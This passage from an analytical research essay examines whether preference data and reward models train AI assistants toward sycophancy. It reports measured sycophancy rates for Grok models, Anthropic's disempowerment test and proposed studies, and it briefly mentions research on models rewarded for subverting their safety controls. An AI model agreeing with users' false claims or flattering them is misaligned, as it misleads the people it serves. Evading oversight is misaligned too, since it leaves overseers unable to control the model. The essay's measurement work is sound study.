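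Sharma and colleagues warn that such ratings could create bad incentives if a developer trained preference models on them. They don't say whether Anthropic does, but they write that in the field generally, human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", alongside synthetic data based on written specifications. The proportion of flagged conversations in the rating data rose over the year, for reasons the team couldn't determine, but stayed below 10%. If a developer trained on ratings like these, a growing part of its data would come from conversations in which approval is a poor guide.

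### Anthropic's test of a newer preference model

The same study tested whether a preference model favors the same kinds of responses as users. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a misleading or overly directive reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a claim or make a decision. The team kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from another Claude model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported disempowerment. The team used the preference model for best-of-N sampling, as in the 2023 study.

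The preference model was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses. Giving it more responses to choose from did not substantially change how often it chose disempowering ones. The team also ran two artificial selectors, one that always avoided disempowering responses and one that always chose them, to show how far selection could lower or raise the rate.

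In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the covariance between disempowerment and reward was close to zero on average. This is a weaker bias toward disempowerment than the thumbs ratings would suggest, a comparison Sharma and colleagues also make. Some step between people's raw reactions and this preference model seems to have removed most of the bias, or the model's training data never contained much of it. Sharma and colleagues don't describe the training data, so it's unclear which explanation is right. They call this a standard preference model but don't say that Anthropic used it to train a released version of Claude.

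The average can be near zero even if the model rewards disempowerment on some prompts and penalises it on others, so the result does not show that Anthropic has solved the problem it found in Claude 2's preference model. The test also mixes false beliefs with moral judgments and personal decisions, which a preference model might well treat differently.

The published examples show that this test is very different from a test of sycophancy. In one, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide for him what to do next. One response tells him to stop and eat. The other gives the same advice but adds that he knows his own situation best. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. On the usual reward-model curve, that gap would mean a labeller chooses the blunter response about 73% of the time. Neither response flatters the user or accepts a mistake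 of his.

In another example, a user wonders whether to put off a difficult talk with a roommate. The response that the preference model favoured and the judge marked as disempowering argues against waiting and tells her to send the message. By the definition of sycophancy used for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, this response is closer to disagreement. The judge's labels were also noisy. The team found responses that gave identical advice but received different labels only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best".

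### Grok 4.1 and AI reward models

xAI has published an actual sycophancy rate for two successive models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses a test from the 2023 study in which the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Its successor, Grok 4.1, did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly. The card doesn't give the number of questions, but even with only 100, a gap of 12 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

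xAI trained Grok 4.1 by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on three kinds of reward: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and scores from AI graders. In its announcement of the model, xAI says that it optimized Grok's style, personality and helpfulness, and that it used advanced reasoning models as reward models for these qualities. If those AI judges caused the increase, a production model can become more sycophantic without any new preference for agreement among human raters. The card doesn't give the judges' criteria.

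The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that the push for emotional intelligence made the model more eager to please. This is plausible but untested. Training also used human feedback, and xAI hasn't reported what happens when it removes either one.

The increase is more striking because xAI also trained Grok 4.1 specifically to give less sycophantic responses, and the 19% and 23% were measured after that training. xAI says the training worked, but gives no figure for a version without it. As at OpenAI, some parts of training seem to have pushed towards sycophancy while another part pushed against it.

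In blind tests during a quiet rollout in the first half of November, users preferred Grok 4.1 to its predecessor about 65% of the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok 4.1 has arrived*. They may have liked its writing or personality, so this doesn't show that they wanted more agreement. Still, xAI is a second example of a company whose new model won user tests despite being more sycophantic than the old one.

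It is also unclear whether user ratings helped train Grok. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes a privacy policy that allows xAI to use thumbs ratings to develop and improve its service, but notes that xAI doesn't directly address the role of such usage data in training.

### Grok 4.6 and a change of test

The company's later figures look far better. In August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a sycophancy rate of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6. The company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, still trains on both human and synthetic reward signals, so a model trained partly on human feedback can still score very low on this kind of test.

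The drop from 19% to 0.04% doesn't show that the models improved, because xAI changed the test. The newer figures come from an internal benchmark that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one that the user states confidently. Without results for Grok 4.1 on the new benchmark or Grok 4.6 on the old one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop comes from the models rather than the change of test. Rates this low also make models hard to compare, since 0.01% is one failure in 10,000 attempts.

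Both tests use questions with right answers, and neither covers praise for a user's work or advice about a quarrel. Grok 4.6 was not yet available in xAI's consumer apps when the company published the card. It was first released through coding tools, office software and xAI's API, where users probably ask for validation less often.

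## Studies that could settle the question

A fair comparison of old and new preference data has to use the same measure for both, which xAI's figures for Grok don't do. Researchers could make that comparison by grading private labels, relabelling the same pairs, testing a private reward model or retraining a model. These studies need very different amounts of access, and only retraining directly tests the effect on a model.

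### Grading private labels and publishing only the margins

The simplest study would run an existing grader over a sample of a company's preference pairs and publish the agreement margin for each type of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader at Meta and have released its code. Meta also holds the preference data for its own models, so it could do this study without giving outsiders access to the data.

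A margin clearly above zero on users' false claims would show that the old finding still holds in direction. If the margin were also close to HH-RLHF's on the same kinds of claim, the finding would hold in size too. A margin at or below zero on false claims would count against the finding, even if the margin on valid claims were large.

The published grader runs on a Google model, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to send private conversations to a competitor. Either company would probably use its own model instead, but changing the grader noticeably changed the result for Community Alignment, so the company should run its substitute grader on HH-RLHF as well as its private data and publish both sets of figures. It should also avoid using the model that originally judged the pairs, since that model would probably repeat its mistakes.

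This design is limited because it examines only the labels. Although OLMo 3's labels penalised agreement with false claims, preference training made the model give up correct answers more often.

### How many pairs the margin needs

Count a pair as +1 if the preferred response is the more agreeable one, −1 if it is the less agreeable one and 0 if the two tie. The margin $m$ is the average of these values, and their variance is $d - m^2$, where $d$ is the share of pairs that don't tie. The number of independent pairs needed to detect a margin is then

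$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - m^2)}{m^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the margin if it is real. In HH-RLHF, $d$ is 0.355 + 0.249 = 0.604 and $m$ is 0.106, so

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.604 - 0.106^2)}{0.106^2} \approx 414$$

| Margin to detect | Pairs that don't tie | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
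| 10.6 points (HH-RLHF) | 60.4% | about 410 |
| 8.6 points (Chatbot Arena) | 48.2% | about 500 |
| 3.4 points (invalid moral claims in HH-RLHF) | 60.4%, assumed | about 4,100 |
| 1.5 points (Community Alignment) | 30.1% | about 10,500 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. This matters most for claims where the user is wrong, which are the most informative but fairly rare. All 4,100 pairs in the table must contain an invalid moral claim. If only one in twenty of the company's pairs does, the company has to grade about 82,000 to find enough.

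Questions about the size of a margin also need more data. Showing that a margin is only half of HH-RLHF's takes about 1,700 pairs, even if we treat HH-RLHF's 10.6 points as exact. A company that graded 410 pairs could truthfully report "no significant preference for agreement" when its data were compatible with a margin of 7 points, so it should publish the confidence interval along with the margin.

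All these numbers assume independent pairs. If $k$ pairs share a source and have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the study needs more pairs by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

In Community Alignment, each four-way choice gives three pairs that all contain the same chosen response. If the correlation between those pairs is 0.5, the study would need 21,000 pairs from 7,000 choices, twice as many pairs as it would need if they were independent.

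Labels from one person are also correlated, so each additional label from that person adds less information. If 20 people label everything and each person's labels have a correlation of only 0.02, the data can never carry more information than 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 independent pairs, however many pairs they label. That is enough to detect a margin like HH-RLHF's but not one like Community Alignment's. A study therefore needs many annotators and a record of who labelled each pair. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available to outsiders don't reliably include annotator IDs, though a company ought to have them.

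### Having different labellers judge the same pairs

Researchers could also give the same pairs to crowdworkers, specialists and AI judges with rubrics. Since the prompts and responses would be identical, any systematic difference in the margin must come from the labellers or their instructions. To separate those two causes, half of each human group would get written guidelines and the other half would only be asked to choose the better response.

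Having both groups label the same pairs also requires fewer labels. Suppose crowdworkers choose the agreeing response 58% of the time and specialists 50%, and the two groups make different choices on 30% of pairs. Detecting the 8-point difference takes about 360 pairs if both groups label all of them, but about 605 pairs per group if each labels its own random sample.

This study would test whether the direction and size of the finding stay the same when the labellers change. The case for applying the finding to current preference data would be stronger if specialists and AI judges favoured agreement with false claims about as much as crowdworkers did, and weaker if they showed no such preference or the opposite one. A drop in every group given guidelines would suggest that the instructions, rather than the labellers' knowledge, caused it.

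Researchers could run this study without a company's permission. HelpSteer3-Preference already includes specialists' labels for its science and code pairs, so they would only need to pay for labels from crowdworkers. They would first have to find the prompts in which the user is mistaken.

The study's main weakness is that hired labellers have no stake in the user's belief. Chatbot Arena data would partly remedy this, because each vote comes from the person who wrote the prompt. If strangers relabelled those pairs and chose the agreeing response less often than the prompt writers did, that would be good evidence for Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people prefer agreement more when they wrote the prompt. The study would still show only what specialists choose, not what share of a company's labels they supply. Its result for the AI judges would also depend on rubrics that the researchers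 wrote themselves.

### Testing a private reward model with matched responses

A company can let outsiders test its reward model without revealing the data it was trained on. The outsiders supply prompts, each with a sycophantic and a corrective response, and the company returns the model's scores. Shapira and colleagues ran this kind of test on open reward models, but differences in tone between the responses may have affected the scores.

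Using each response twice removes much of that problem. One user believes that bats are blind and another believes that they can see. Both get the same two responses, and an invented reward model gives these scores:

| User's belief | Response: bats are blind | Response: bats can see |
|---|---|---|
| Bats are blind | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Bats can see | −0.6 | 1.6 |

The true response wins both times, so a simple count of wins would show no problem. But each response scores higher when the user already believes it. Half the difference between the two gaps gives the reward for agreement itself:

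$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4 - 1.0) - (-0.6 - 1.6)\big] = 0.8$$

Each response is worded the same in both rows, so a fixed advantage from better writing cancels out. By a similar calculation, being true gives a response an advantage of 1.4. On a more obscure claim, where that advantage drops below 0.8, the reward model would score the agreeable falsehood higher.

A positive reward for agreement would mean that the bias has reached the training signal, while a reward at or below zero would count against the finding. To compare the size of the bias, researchers could run the same prompts through a reward model trained only on HH-RLHF, but they would need to convert both sets of scores into expected win rates. The test also works for an AI judge that scores by rubric. It can work for DPO too, because the DPO formula gives an implied score, but the company would need to supply the probability of each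 response before and after training.

This test gives only indirect evidence of how the reward model affects the assistant, because the researchers' matched responses may not resemble what the assistant writes, and the reward model may be one of several training signals with undisclosed weights. If the reward model does score agreement higher, the test also can't show whether that came from the preference labels or from the language model the company built the reward model on.

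### Training the same model on different data

A company could measure the effect directly by training one copy of an SFT model on a crowdworker dataset and another copy on its own production preference data, with the same method and number of pairs. Blank and colleagues used this approach to compare the parts of OLMo 3's dataset.

The older finding about the data's effect on models would hold for production data if both datasets made the model more sycophantic by similar amounts. It would not hold if the crowdworker data increased sycophancy and the production data had no effect or reduced it. If neither dataset changed sycophancy, the result would be inconclusive, because there may have been too little training or the starting model may have had too little room to change.

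Swapping whole datasets changes the prompts, responses and labels together. To isolate the effect of the labels, the company would train more copies of the model on identical pairs labelled by different groups. The relabelling study could supply these pairs. Training a copy on reversed labels would test whether it matters which response the labellers preferred.

Huang and Cai found that models can yield equally often but on different questions, so the company should compare results question by question. It should also try several starting models, because across 29 of Huang and Cai's training histories, yielding typically changed by about 11 points between the base model and the released one, rising in some histories and falling in others.

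Such a study would be expensive because each dataset needs several training runs, since a single run can be off by a few points by chance. A company would probably use a small model to save money, and the result might not hold for its flagship assistant, which also goes through further training with other rewards.

### A rough estimate from public results

Until someone runs one of these studies, an outsider can reweight the public margins to match a company's mix of prompts:

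$$\hat m = q_1m_1 + q_2m_2 + \cdots + q_km_k$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of the company's pairs with claims of type $j$, and $m_j$ is the margin for that type in a public dataset. The table applies the margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured to two hypothetical products, counting only pairs in which the user makes a claim.

| | General assistant | Advice service |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | 50% | 20% |
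| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 10% | 10% |
| Contested, factual | 20% | 15% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 15% | 35% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 5% | 20% |
| Estimated margin using HH-RLHF | +13.1 | +11.7 |
| Estimated margin using Chatbot Arena | +13.9 | +16.7 |
| Estimated margin using Community Alignment | +3.0 | +2.0 |

The estimate differs by as much as 15 points between public datasets, but by no more than 3 points between the two products. The advice service has the higher estimated margin in some datasets but not in others.

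Reweighting corrects only for the mix of prompts. It assumes that the company's annotators would treat each type of claim exactly as the public dataset's annotators did, and that both groups had similar choices between responses. If the company hired specialists or told annotators to check the user's premise, every $m_j$ could be wrong. I would use the method to rule out differences in prompts as an explanation, not to estimate any company's actual margin. Even the mix is hard to find out, since Meta's percentages for Llama 3 break prompts down by subject, such as coding, and not by whether the user was right.

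### Who could get access

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic has gone further so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

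The terms Reuters describes don't mention preference data, but they exclude customer data, which probably rules out users' ratings and conversations. METR might still be able to get access to comparisons made by paid contractors. However, its job is to assess serious risks, so it would first have to decide that sycophancy was worth studying.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes terms under which assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", depending on what each evaluation needs. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes four scopes of work, none of which mentions preference data or sycophancy. For example, METR will look for misaligned behaviour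 in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally during training.

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is the closest in form to the studies described here. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to find out whether training rewards models for subverting their own safety controls. If OpenAI widened the scope, the same access to training data and intermediate models could support a study of whether training rewards agreement.

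Transluce has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and during that time it can request access beyond the original scope. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what the team requested and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce asked for agreement margins and OpenAI refused, the public would therefore learn of the refusal.

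Several safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

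European regulators may be able to get information about developers' current preference data without their voluntary cooperation. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, to demand documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act scheduled enforcement for general-purpose models to begin in August 2026. Providers must document how they obtained and selected their training data, so preference data seem to be in scope, although the Act doesn't name them. The Office would still need a compliance question or a suspected systemic risk to justify a request, and confidentiality rules would keep most of what it received from the public.

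State laws look less promising. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act has a similar focus. If such a law made audits compulsory, auditors would have little reason to examine preference labels unless legislators added sycophancy to the risks the law covers.

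### Releases that would protect users and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to withhold preference data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude 4's training data include data from users who opted in, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes a similar statement about information from OpenAI's users. Permission to train on a conversation does not include permission to publish it, and a conversation about a marriage or an illness can identify someone even without a name.

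The other reason is commercial. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some training information is commercially sensitive. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property. The concern is reasonable, because after Anthropic released HH-RLHF, Meta used it to train Llama 2.

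A table of margins would meet both concerns, because it contains no conversations and reveals almost nothing about how to build an assistant. The company could leave out any group with fewer than 100 pairs, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. For the reward-model test, it could limit the number of queries and return only averages, so nobody could collect enough scores to train a copy. It could also release contractors' labels from a retired model, after checking them for personal details.

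For machine-generated pairs, a count of which models wrote the responses would help. Blank and colleagues used such counts to calculate the average sycophancy of the models behind the chosen responses:

$$s_C = \frac{n_1s_1 + n_2s_2 + \cdots}{n_1 + n_2 + \cdots}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chosen responses from model $i$, and $s_i$ is how often that model gives up a correct answer under pressure. Repeating the calculation for the rejected responses gives a figure to compare with the first. Outsiders could measure $s_i$ for any model they can use. The result could suggest a problem but not prove one, because differences in the models' general ability predicted the outcome about as well.

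Whatever a company releases, an outside evaluator should choose the sample and fix the method beforehand. Otherwise the company could grade several batches and publish the one with the lowest margin.
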